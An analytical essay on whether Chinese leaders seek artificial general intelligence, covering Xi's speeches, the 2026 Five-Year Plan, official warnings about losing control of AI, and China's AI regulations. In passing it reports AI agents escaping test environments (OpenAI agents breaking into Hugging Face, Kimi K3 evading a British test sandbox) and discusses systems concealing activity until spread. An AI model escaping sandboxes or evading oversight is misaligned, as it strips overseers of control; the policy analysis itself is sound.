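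Xi took up the plan at a Politburo study session in October 2018, where he called faster development of new-generation AI a "key strategic lever" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The state broadcaster CCTV was still repeating that sentence in July 2026, in *新思想引领新征程丨人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026). Xi also urged scientists to explore uncharted areas at the frontier of AI and to make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems.

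Xi's speech adds hardly any evidence about AGI ambitions. Its call for breakthroughs comes almost word for word from the 2017 plan, where it is a basic principle for all AI research. Xi was putting his authority behind the existing plan, which made AI as a whole more important to officials. Johnson argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, but acknowledges that Xi did not use the term "general AI".

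### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

Five months after the release of ChatGPT, the readout of the Politburo's regular spring review of the economy became the first central text to treat general AI as a goal in its own right. In the readout, which Heide reproduces, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, to build an environment for innovation, and to attach importance to preventing risks.

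The Politburo used the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), for the technology and for its risks. This sentence comes closer than any other central text to stating Beijing's terms for supporting general AI, which are that officials should develop it while watching for danger. It does not identify the risks or require that they be dealt with before development goes ahead.

It is harder to establish what the Politburo meant by the term. The People's Daily article that contrasted general AI with specialised AI is the usual evidence for the modest meaning, general-purpose AI, and Chan reads it that way. But the longer extract that Chan quotes supports the ambitious meaning, AGI, at least as well. It says general AI is "also known as strong AI", an old name for machine intelligence on a par with human intelligence. It also describes a system that draws inferences as people do, recalls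 relevant experience when it meets a new task, and solves the task creatively, which is close to a definition of AGI.

The article doesn't settle what the Politburo meant by the term, because a newspaper's explanation has less authority than the readout, and its writer may have understood the term better or worse than the Politburo did. The article also gave a fairly modest example of general AI, a system that takes in text, images and speech together, which ordinary chatbots could soon do. A reader in 2023 could have concluded that general AI meant either a machine with human-like understanding or the next version of ChatGPT.

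### Xi's priorities in 2025 and early 2026

Xi spoke about AI again at a Politburo session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He described AI as a strategic technology that would lead a new technological revolution, and told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. He called for advances in basic theory but did not mention general AI.

Johnson reads the session as a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon" and says that Xi put equal weight on frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment. However, the official headline, as listed in the Beijing Institute of Technology's (2025) compulsory reading for staff and students, calls for self-reliance, a prominent "application orientation" and healthy, orderly development. Officials who read only the headline would not have learned that Xi also wanted a breakthrough to AGI.

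In January 2026 Xi gave the Politburo a speech on what China calls future industries, meaning immature technologies that may become large businesses. The Party journal *Qiushi* published it in full as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), roughly "Planning ahead for future industries". Xi listed the main areas of effort up to 2030 as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks.

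Xi left general AI off that list, though it would fit well. One explanation is that AI already has its own national programme and doesn't need to be listed among the future industries. But he included embodied AI, and if he considered general AI more important, this was an obvious occasion to mention it. His advice on pace also doesn't sound like a call to race. He told officials to begin with what was easy and near before moving to what was hard and distant, and he warned local governments against blindly following fashions and burning money.

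### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 put general AI into China's most authoritative kind of planning document. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan mentions general AI once, in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data.

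The verbs in these plans are a rough guide to how strongly the state is committed to each technology. The plans call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies. Officials are to speed up breakthroughs in the basic theory and core technology of AI, "encourage" innovation in agents, robots and systems that handle several kinds of data, and "explore" (*tansuo*, 探索) general AI.

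Under the plan, officials are also to explore spring and autumn school holidays and a longer period of compulsory education. Extending compulsory education would be an expensive national reform, so the drafters use "explore" for major policies as well as minor ones. They use it when the state is interested in something but has not decided how, or whether, to do it. They were similarly tentative about the ultra-large computing clusters that a race to AGI would need, asking officials to study the case for building them.

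The plan's next sentence helps settle what the drafters meant by general AI. It calls for "general large models" (*tongyong da moxing*, 通用大模型) and models for particular industries to develop side by side. The drafters evidently had an everyday term for the technology behind today's chatbots. If general AI meant the same thing, there would be no path to it left to explore. This is the plan's strongest evidence for the ambitious reading, though the drafters may have meant only a more versatile system than current models. It also counts against Johnson's reading of the industry ministry's June 2025 instruction on "general large models", since the drafters kept the two ideas apart.

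The wording probably comes from the city of Beijing, which promised in May 2023 to explore "new paths" to general AI and named embodied and brain-inspired systems as those paths. Both are alternatives to building ever larger language models, or at least additions to it. If the national drafters borrowed the phrase and its meaning, they were asking for research into several possible routes, as one would expect from a government that doubted whether the present route led to AGI.

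Specialists writing for DigiChina interpreted the phrase differently. Paul Triolo translated it as "artificial general intelligence" and listed it among the plan's ambitions for AI. Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI" and emphasised how little space the plan gave it. She noted that the premier's 2026 work report, which sets the government's agenda for one year, did not mention it. She inferred from the word "pathways" that officials saw it as a longer-term goal and meanwhile wanted to get economic value from other kinds of AI.

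Costigan's point about timing is persuasive, but it fits poorly with her translation. A goal that belongs in a five-year plan but is too distant for a one-year plan sounds like something Chinese companies had not yet built.

The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* called the mention concerning. But it said the drafters probably did not understand what might be history's most important invention, because they had given it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter replied that the Chinese phrase had appeared in AI plans since 2017. A later reply was that the 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and that a Five-Year Plan would commit state resources in a way the 2017 document had not.

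Ignorance is only one possible explanation for the brevity. Officials who understood AGI but did not expect it before 2030 could reasonably have written the same half-sentence. So could officials who disagreed and settled on a verb that did not commit any of them to a position.

The plan's safety provisions, two chapters later, do not distinguish general AI from other AI. Officials are to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to improve algorithm registration and safety assessment. The provisions set no capability level at which developers would have to stop or meet stricter conditions.

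### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) does not mention general AI or superintelligence. Xi gave the speech on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, which he had never before attended in person. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his richest remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. Those summaries could have omitted references to AGI, but the government published this speech in full.

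The setting may partly explain Xi's silence on AGI. He was addressing foreign guests, many from developing countries, and offering them training places and a weather-warning system, so announcing that China wanted to build AGI would not have suited the occasion.

Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked for more innovation, industrial development and practical use. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", which suggests that Beijing has prepared for something stranger than those earlier technologies. He did not say how capable he expected the machines to become.

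He gave safety more space than the earlier texts had. In the second of his four proposals, which was on safety, he called for AI to be a "trusted tool" and always remain under human control. The speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Arcesati.

In his Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English translation reduces this to a general promise to "constantly refine" the measures, which drops the link to the speed of development. The Chinese wording also assumes that development will continue. Xi compared success to a fine steed that gallops "with both speed and stability", which suggests that he does not want China to stay away from very powerful AI.

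### Johnson's chain of inference

Johnson concludes from these texts that AGI is central, but only through several steps. He argues that the 2017 plan defined "new generation AI" to include general intelligence. Because Xi has used the phrase ever since, Johnson reads his calls for frontier breakthroughs as also calling for AGI. In Johnson's account, AI Plus then turned the ambition into dated national targets.

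The paper's definition of new-generation AI is its weakest part. In the 2017 plan, the fragment about general AI is one research topic among dozens, not a definition of new-generation AI. The same box lists quantum AI, so by the paper's reasoning every speech by Xi on new-generation AI would be a call for quantum AI. Johnson also cites a line about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation (*fanhua*, 泛化) means performing well on data that was not used in training. A system that only recognises tumours needs that ability as much as a chatbot does. The paper also quotes the 2017 plan's use of the Chinese term for general AI, but later claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

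Chan is right that the AI Plus programme makes no direct reference to AGI, and none of the passages that Johnson quotes from it contains the term. Johnson describes its lines on scientific foundation models, "AI-native enterprises" and agents as "AGI-adjacent", and concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation. But the programme's numerical targets, set out in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), are for how widely people and organisations use AI devices and agents. Officials could meet these targets with the models of 2025, without any progress towards AGI.

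Johnson's paper leaves out the Politburo's April 2023 sentence on general AI, the best evidence available to him. That sentence would have strengthened his claim that leaders had endorsed general AI, but undermined his account of a steady rise from distant prospect to explicit goal. The central texts show no such rise. The leadership studied general AI in 2017, did not mention it in 2018, attached importance to it in 2023, left it out in 2025, and explored it in March 2026. Xi left it out again in July.

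Johnson's claim that Beijing does not treat frontier research and applications as rivals is better supported. Almost all of these texts include basic theory alongside adoption. The CSET study of Wuhan similarly describes how exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. On this view, a speech about factories and hospitals may also be about the route to AGI. That is possible but very hard to test, because both frontier research and ordinary commercial software would count as evidence for it.

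In the paper, Johnson also predicted that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents. Five months later, the Five-Year Plan did name general AI, as Johnson's argument might have suggested. On capability, however, it only called for a system for evaluating models and did not specify what the models should be able to do.

### Chan's case for indifference

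Chan argues that references to AGI are scarce partly because Chinese officials are uncertain whether current methods lead to it. Their documents, he says, set timetables for adoption but never for a sudden jump in capability. He also argues that officials do not think the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage, partly because Chinese companies have caught up before, in electric vehicles and consumer internet services. Chan adds that leaders see AI much as they once saw the internet. The list of inventions in Xi's July speech fits that explanation well, but Xi's question about thinking machines fits it less well.

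Chan also thinks Beijing is unlikely to be hiding a secret AGI programme, because state bodies discuss general AI openly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report covering AGI in January 2026. Company founders also talk about AGI in interviews, which censors would presumably prevent if they wanted to conceal a national effort. This is a reasonable argument that the state is not suppressing the term, but it cannot rule out a classified military project, which would have little need to involve the founders of chatbot companies.

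Chan's weakest claim is that official uses of the Chinese term "seem to be talking about" general-purpose AI. That reading fits some local policies, which offer the same computing subsidies and data sets that any AI policy would, but it fits poorly with the People's Daily article and the Five-Year Plan, which appeared a month after his post. His main conclusion, that official words and actions do not support an all-out rush to AGI, does not depend on the translation. Even if every official use of the term meant human-level AI, central texts would have used it only three times in nine years, with the verbs "research", "attach importance to" and "explore".

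The texts therefore support a position between Johnson's and Chan's. General AI is an approved but low-ranking research aim, which fits the stance of promoting AGI as one aim among many. A Five-Year Plan includes AGI, though under an ambiguous name, and no central text names it as something to prevent. Leaders who had decided to refuse AGI would have had no reason to include it in the plan and good reason to ask officials to prevent it.

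### What the phrase commits officials to

In January 2026 Xi told ministers and provincial leaders that Five-Year Plans help the Party to lead, concentrate resources on major tasks, look ahead and keep its work continuous, according to Xinhua's *习近平在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班开班式上发表重要讲话* (2026). If so, even half a sentence about general AI in a plan should affect policy.

Contributors to DigiChina's forum on the plan were more guarded. Triolo said that the plans had become high-level guidance long ago. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, called this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Charles Sun of Yale argued that signals matter only if someone acts on them, and that the plan uses money to get companies to act. For instance, the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage when government buyers compare bids.

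The plan mentions general AI but gives no number, date, budget or responsible ministry for it. Other goals in the plan are measurable. For example, machines are to do more than 80 per cent of the work of ploughing, sowing and harvesting. None of the plan's targets depends on general AI, so a provincial governor could do nothing about it until 2030 and still meet them all.

The phrase is more useful as permission. A university, ministry or city that wants to fund AGI research can now cite the country's highest planning document, and a regulator who wanted to stop the research would have to justify blocking something the plan says to explore. Murphy notes that the plan also gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects. A firm whose founder believes in AGI could use that freedom to pursue it, even if no official shares the belief.

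The participant in the online discussion who expected the phrase to commit state resources also expected "more concrete policy docs in the coming months". By December 2026, enough time had passed for some to appear, and the main economic agencies had explained several times how they would carry out the plan's AI chapters.

In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, set out five lines of work. Yicai's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) lists them as home-grown innovation, applications, cooperation within the industry, openness abroad, and safety. General AI was not among them. In November the agency said it would use practical deployment to drive technical innovation, starting with dangerous and dirty jobs such as mining and disaster relief. That statement, reported in CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026), did not name general AI either.

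The industry ministry came closer to addressing general AI. Its vice-minister, Xin Guobin, described its plans in August, as Zhao and Zhou (2026) reported for the state news agency in *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*. The ministry will support chips for training advanced models, as well as research on brain-inspired intelligence and on world models, which learn how their surroundings behave so that they can predict the effects of an action. Xin also promised work on "value alignment", or methods for making AI act on human values, so that people would both use AI and control it.

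In 2023 the city of Beijing named brain-inspired intelligence as one of the paths to general AI, and many researchers hope that world models will be another. The ministry may therefore be exploring paths to general AI without using the term, in which case a search for the term will miss the work. But Xin presented the research as part of a policy of putting AI into manufacturing and said that applications would lead the way, so the ministry could be funding it just to get better factory robots.

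Provincial plans contain little more on general AI. At the end of July, the government of Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, issued a five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its opening sets the goal of becoming a leading centre for AI innovation and application, with a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission also drafted a companion plan for AI Plus, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*. Its table of contents lists nine chapters and has no heading on general AI, even though the city has an institute for general AI.

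The Chongqing draft has a heading about speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化), which sounds like agents that improve themselves. If the planners mean that, a provincial document on applying AI contains something closer to recursive self-improvement than any central text does. But the phrase may equally be a grand way of saying that the city's agents should get better with use.

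The response in 2023 was much quicker. Beijing city issued measures within weeks, Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan with general AI in its title, and Shanghai later announced a programme that divided the subject into five fields. So local officials can act on a phrase about general AI when they think the leadership wants them to. They may do so again, since ministries were still publishing detailed plans well into the second year of the previous Five-Year Plan. But in the first nine months of the current plan, the agencies that spoke publicly about AI talked mostly about mines, factories and robots.

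## What officials say about losing control of AI

The standard safety formula in plans and speeches reveals little about what officials think could go wrong, but several longer warnings from 2026 reveal more. Some describe AI escaping human control, which is what China's leaders fear, according to the controllability argument. Each warning also includes proposed remedies. These are a better guide to policy than the fears, because anyone who wanted China to refuse AGI would eventually have to suggest not building it.

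### A scientist's warning in the People's Daily

On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily published a dialogue, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), roughly "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, spoke to Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Some scientists, including pioneers of AI, had recently backed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

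Zeng distinguished sharply between AGI and superintelligence. In the English excerpts that China Daily ran a month later, he described AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. He said a superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, he said, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

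He wanted developers to put safety first, build it in from the start, and not lower the guardrails for fear of making a model less capable. He thought they could handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. He expected the current method of teaching AI human values through people's feedback to stop working for superintelligence, and hoped that such a machine would develop empathy and moral intuition of its own. He also wanted an effective international institution, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

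Zeng added that it was "better to slow down a bit" to lay a solid foundation for safety. None of the officials and Party writers discussed below asked for that much. But he was talking about superintelligence, so someone could fully agree with him and still support building AGI. His hope for a machine with morals of its own also assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence. That hope doesn't fit easily with the official demand for human control, because a machine that acts on its own moral intuition is not obviously under anyone's control, including the Party's.

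Zeng is a scientist, not an official, and China Daily noted that his views were not necessarily its own, so the dialogue is mainly evidence of what the Party's newspaper is willing to print. It also bears on the dispute over what *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) means, because Zeng defined AGI by comparison with human intelligence. The newspaper had therefore published the term's ambitious meaning two months before the Five-Year Plan used the term.

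### Six risks from the Minister of State Security

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, has far more power than Zeng, and he worries about different things. His signed essay came out on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of the CAC, the internet regulator. The financial news site JRJ published his six categories of risk in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), in this order:

| Category | What Chen fears | Where the danger comes from |
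|---|---|---|
| Political security | Cheap deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattacks | Models that find software flaws in bulk and chain them into attacks | Some states and organisations, using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted spying, and sensitive data leaving the country | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users of foreign AI, and insecure open-source agents |
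| Unequal development | Export controls, closed models and monopolies over standards | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology itself, people who misuse data, and laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | Faster and more precise targeting, as in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran | Rival armed forces |

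Chen put political security first. He noted that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and wrote that AI-made propaganda directly threatened the country's political system and ideology. He also warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. The essay does not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke observed in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

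None of the six categories is AI escaping human control. Chen came closest when he warned about the "lobster" agents, open-source tools that became a craze in the first half of 2026, but his concern was that outsiders could use them to take over a user's device. He likewise treated Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as weapons in foreign hands. He did not cite an obvious example of AI escaping control from only two months earlier, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

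Chen's job as head of the security ministry partly explains his focus on spies and threats to the regime. Other officials had already taken up loss of control. The CAC, whose magazine printed his essay, oversaw a 2024 safety framework that included the risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about it in the framework's second version. Chen's list therefore shows which dangers his ministry ranks highest, but not that the Chinese state has overlooked the rest.

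China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for closer coordination between departments and stronger security reviews. He also wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, more research on where AI is heading, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. He did not propose slowing AI development, though a law that covered research could in principle restrict the training of powerful models.

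Some of Chen's remedies would speed up Chinese AI development. He asked for more research into the basic principles of AI and into chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a "strategic industry" and innovation the primary driving force, with security as the baseline. His fourth risk is that other countries will deny China advanced technology. Since he considers a shortage of advanced AI a threat to national security, he is unlikely to favour giving it up.

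### Control and speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, used Chen's essay to argue that China and the United States are having different debates about AI. Lee says Americans are debating safety and speed, or how quickly the most capable models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. Their main worry is what the model itself might do. In China, Lee says, the dominant debate is about control and speed, because the Party wants AI to spread through the economy quickly but worries that this will weaken its command over information, data and social order.

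The distinction affects which remedies make sense. In the American debate, slowing the development of frontier models is an obvious remedy, even if few people in government want it. Slowing development does little for a security official worried about deepfakes. Such an official can deal with them by labelling content, registering algorithms and punishing people who spread rumours, while laboratories go on training larger models. Most of Chen's remedies are of this kind. Lee concluded that Chen sees security as the political condition that allows development to continue.

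Lee placed the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the planning agency and the industry ministry on the side of speed. Lee acknowledged that the division is rough. For instance, the industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind the safety framework. A smaller group, which includes academics and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is concerned with frontier risks. The laboratory's risk framework has "yellow lines" and "red lines". Lee judged that this group had much less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee also found little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces wanted restraint.

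Lee also asked whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" over AI. To a safety researcher, the phrase means that people can correct or stop a system, but a Party official may also mean that the right people can. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly would meet the researcher's definition, but it would alarm the Party if the owner were a dissident or an overly powerful company.

Lee relies heavily on a single essay by the head of an intelligence service, who was bound to put the regime's security first. A Party journal soon published a warning much closer to the American kind.

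### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (青原). Most of the essay is about diplomacy, but one sentence attracted almost all the foreign attention.

In that sentence, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan stated the first claim as fact and hedged the other two with "might". The sentence did not name any models, but readers might have thought of the OpenAI agents or of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that got around the restrictions of a British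 government test environment in August.

Qing Yuan supported the warning in an earlier passage, writing that advanced agents show complex signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional evaluation methods cannot easily predict the limits of their abilities. Regulators therefore have to govern systems whose abilities keep changing. Chen's list includes no worry of this kind about the technology itself.

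The warning also supports Qing Yuan's argument that no single country can cope alone with AI risks that cross borders. It comes last in a list of such risks, after faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then criticises export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, which are familiar Chinese complaints about the United States. A sceptic could therefore read the line about human survival as one more argument for Beijing's diplomacy. But faked recordings and hacked power grids already cross borders, so the author, or an editor, chose to include something more alarming than the argument required.

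The remedies are much milder than the warning:

- **Technology for governance.** Countries should develop and share tools for tracing software flaws, spotting deepfakes and assessing risks, so that governments can respond sooner.
- **Room for industry.** Regulators should leave companies reasonable space to experiment and let AI deliver its full value to the real economy.
- **Red lines and human control.** Governments should draw safety lines that nobody may cross and ensure that AI always remains under human control.
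- **Cooperation on easy subjects first.** Countries should build trust through work on climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and make full use of the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Qing Yuan's main complaint about governance is that it lags behind the technology. The essay recommends speeding up governance, does not propose slowing the technology, and calls for innovation and risk control to advance together. None of its remedies is designed for an AI that develops its own goals. The passage on human control comes closest, but it repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word and adds no method for keeping that control. The red lines could matter a great deal, depending on what they forbid, but the essay does not specify this.

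### Who wrote it, and how much it counts

*Qiushi* gave no post or affiliation for Qing Yuan. Party publications often use pen names for commentary by their staff or by a group of writers. The People's Daily signs many of its commentaries on foreign affairs "Zhong Sheng", and *Qiushi* has used "Qiu Shi" (秋石), which sounds like its own title. If Qing Yuan is a similar name, the essay probably expresses a view the journal's editors share, but it could also be the pen name of a single scholar or official. The byline alone does not show that the leadership commissioned the essay.

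The journal has standing, and its editors are unlikely to have missed a sentence about human survival. On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This version kept the warning about survival but left out the remedies, though it linked to the full text. If the sentence had been a mistake, the editors would have had good reason to cut it then.

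But a *Qiushi* essay does not bind any ministry, and other writers did not immediately adopt its language. On 1 December the People's Daily published Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), on building a "safe and controllable" system for developing AI. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, mentioned loss of control as a cause of risks to public safety and ethics, but did not write about human survival or an intelligence explosion. He wanted developers to manage risk from a model's initial research to its retirement, with audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems. He also recommended lighter rules for low-risk uses and a list of forbidden practices. A provincial academic has less standing than *Qiushi*, but his article is probably closer to how officials usually discuss the subject.

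Foreign readers translated *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", an English term for a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. jacquesthibs reported that some Chinese readers took the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption, an epidemic breaking out or a sudden surge in business. Qing Yuan did not use *baozha* (爆炸), a more literal Chinese word for an explosion.

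The context favours the stronger translation. Qing Yuan describes agents that keep evolving and a technology that improves rapidly and autonomously, which together come close to recursive self-improvement, but the same words could also describe human engineers rapidly releasing better models. Even on this looser reading, Qing Yuan warns that AI might acquire dangerous goals during a surge in its abilities. That threat is less exotic and possibly nearer, because AI would not need to design its own successors.

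Matt Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. His judgement is as much about the outlet as the idea, because an expert commentary on the CAC's website had already linked loss of control to human survival when explaining the 2025 safety framework. By November 2026 the idea had reached *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. The readers who took the essay as *Qiushi*'s own view could accept this and still doubt that policy had changed. The essay's remedies support that doubt, because they would require very little that officials were not already doing.

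### Why belief in the danger has not meant refusal

Xi has called for measures against loss of control of AI, and *Qiushi* has published a warning that frontier models are already showing signs of it. These warnings make it hard to argue that Beijing regards the risk as a Western fantasy. They also go beyond leaders' earlier calls for "controllable" AI. As the Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024, the context of those calls had for years suggested that leaders meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

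The controllability argument requires something close to a belief that nobody can prevent a disaster, which is different from thinking that one is possible or likely. None of these authors expresses that belief about AGI. Zeng comes nearest, but only about superintelligence, and even he hopes that the right kind of development could make it safe. The others propose monitoring, reviews, audits, laws and emergency responses, which would be pointless if they thought control was impossible.

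Part of their confidence may come from the state's power over people and infrastructure. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo described the attitude that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. This would work against many kinds of failure, and few other governments could act as quickly. It would work less well against an open-weight model with copies on computers around the world, or a system that concealed what it was doing until it had spread. China's leading companies release many open-weight models, so Beijing has helped create the first of these weaknesses.

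Official doctrine also treats safety as helping development. Two days after Xi's July speech, the state news agency Xinhua explained the phrase "always under human control" in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The article said the aim was to promote AI development in a healthy, safe and orderly way, not to shackle it. It expanded on Xi's image of AI as a fine horse, saying that speed and steadiness support each other. Officials trained in this way of thinking would see a warning about AI as a reason to improve controls, and would need a further argument to conclude that they should abandon the technology.

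Two of the warnings also strengthen the case against China stopping advanced AI development on its own. Chen fears American models that can attack Chinese infrastructure, and abandoning advanced AI would leave China less able to defend itself against them. Qing Yuan argues that the dangers cross borders and that no country can contain them alone. Neither argument shows that Beijing would accept binding limits on its own laboratories under an international agreement. In the same month as Chen's essay, the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

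The proposals could still lead to limits on development, for example if regulators forbade companies to train a model that had failed a test for loss of control. Qing Yuan and Zhang both want red lines, and Zhang wants safety requirements to apply during development. But Zhang reserves the strictest checks for high-risk applications, so a company could train an extremely capable model and face little scrutiny until it decided how to use it.

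## The rules on AI: what they restrict and what they leave open

China has regulated algorithms since 2022, and most of its binding AI rules apply only when a company offers something to the public. To keep anyone from building AGI, the state would need a different kind of rule. It could limit how capable a model may be, require tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons or evading human control, or let officials stop a training run. By December 2026, no Chinese rule set such a limit or clearly required such tests. The ethics review measures of April 2026 came closest to letting officials stop training.

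### Chatbots, labels and AI companions

Under the algorithm rules of March 2022, a recommendation service must file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide to the regulations by the law firm Han Kun. This covers a short-video app but not a program that inspects welds. Later rules kept this criterion, and the January 2023 rules on deepfakes extended the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology.

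The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply the same criterion to chatbots. A provider must train on lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. Its product must uphold "core socialist values". If the model produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter. A chatbot that can influence opinion, as any popular one can, also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

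Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption matters more for AGI than any duty the measures impose, because a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it for its own research. The measures do not apply until the laboratory offers the model to the public.

Labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated content after it has been produced. Providers must attach a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files. These rules make propaganda and fraud easier to trace, but they apply in the same way however capable the model is.

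Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. The draft would have made companies have a human take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Regulators had also relaxed the generative AI rules between draft and final version, so this was at least the second time they had dropped a requirement that companies would have found hard to meet at scale.

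The CAC wants to write the same approach into a more senior regulation. In July 2026 it published a draft revision of the 2000 rules on internet information services. CCTV's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that a company would need the telecoms regulator's approval to offer any such service, and a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. Wang Limei, a law professor, told the broadcaster that these services now include AI agents, and that approval would stop unsound ones from entering the market. The approval requirement would not affect an agent used only inside the company that developed it.

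### Ethics review before research begins

The ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026, do apply to research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before work starts, or pay an outside service centre to do so. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

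Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). CSET, which translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the aim is to confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

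Some projects also need a review by outside experts. China Electronics News (中国电子报) lists three kinds:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

National state-owned companies apply to the ministry that supervises them, and most other organisations apply to local government. The authorities appoint a panel, which must reply within 30 days. The committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. It generally checks on the project at least every six months and restarts the review if the risks change substantially.

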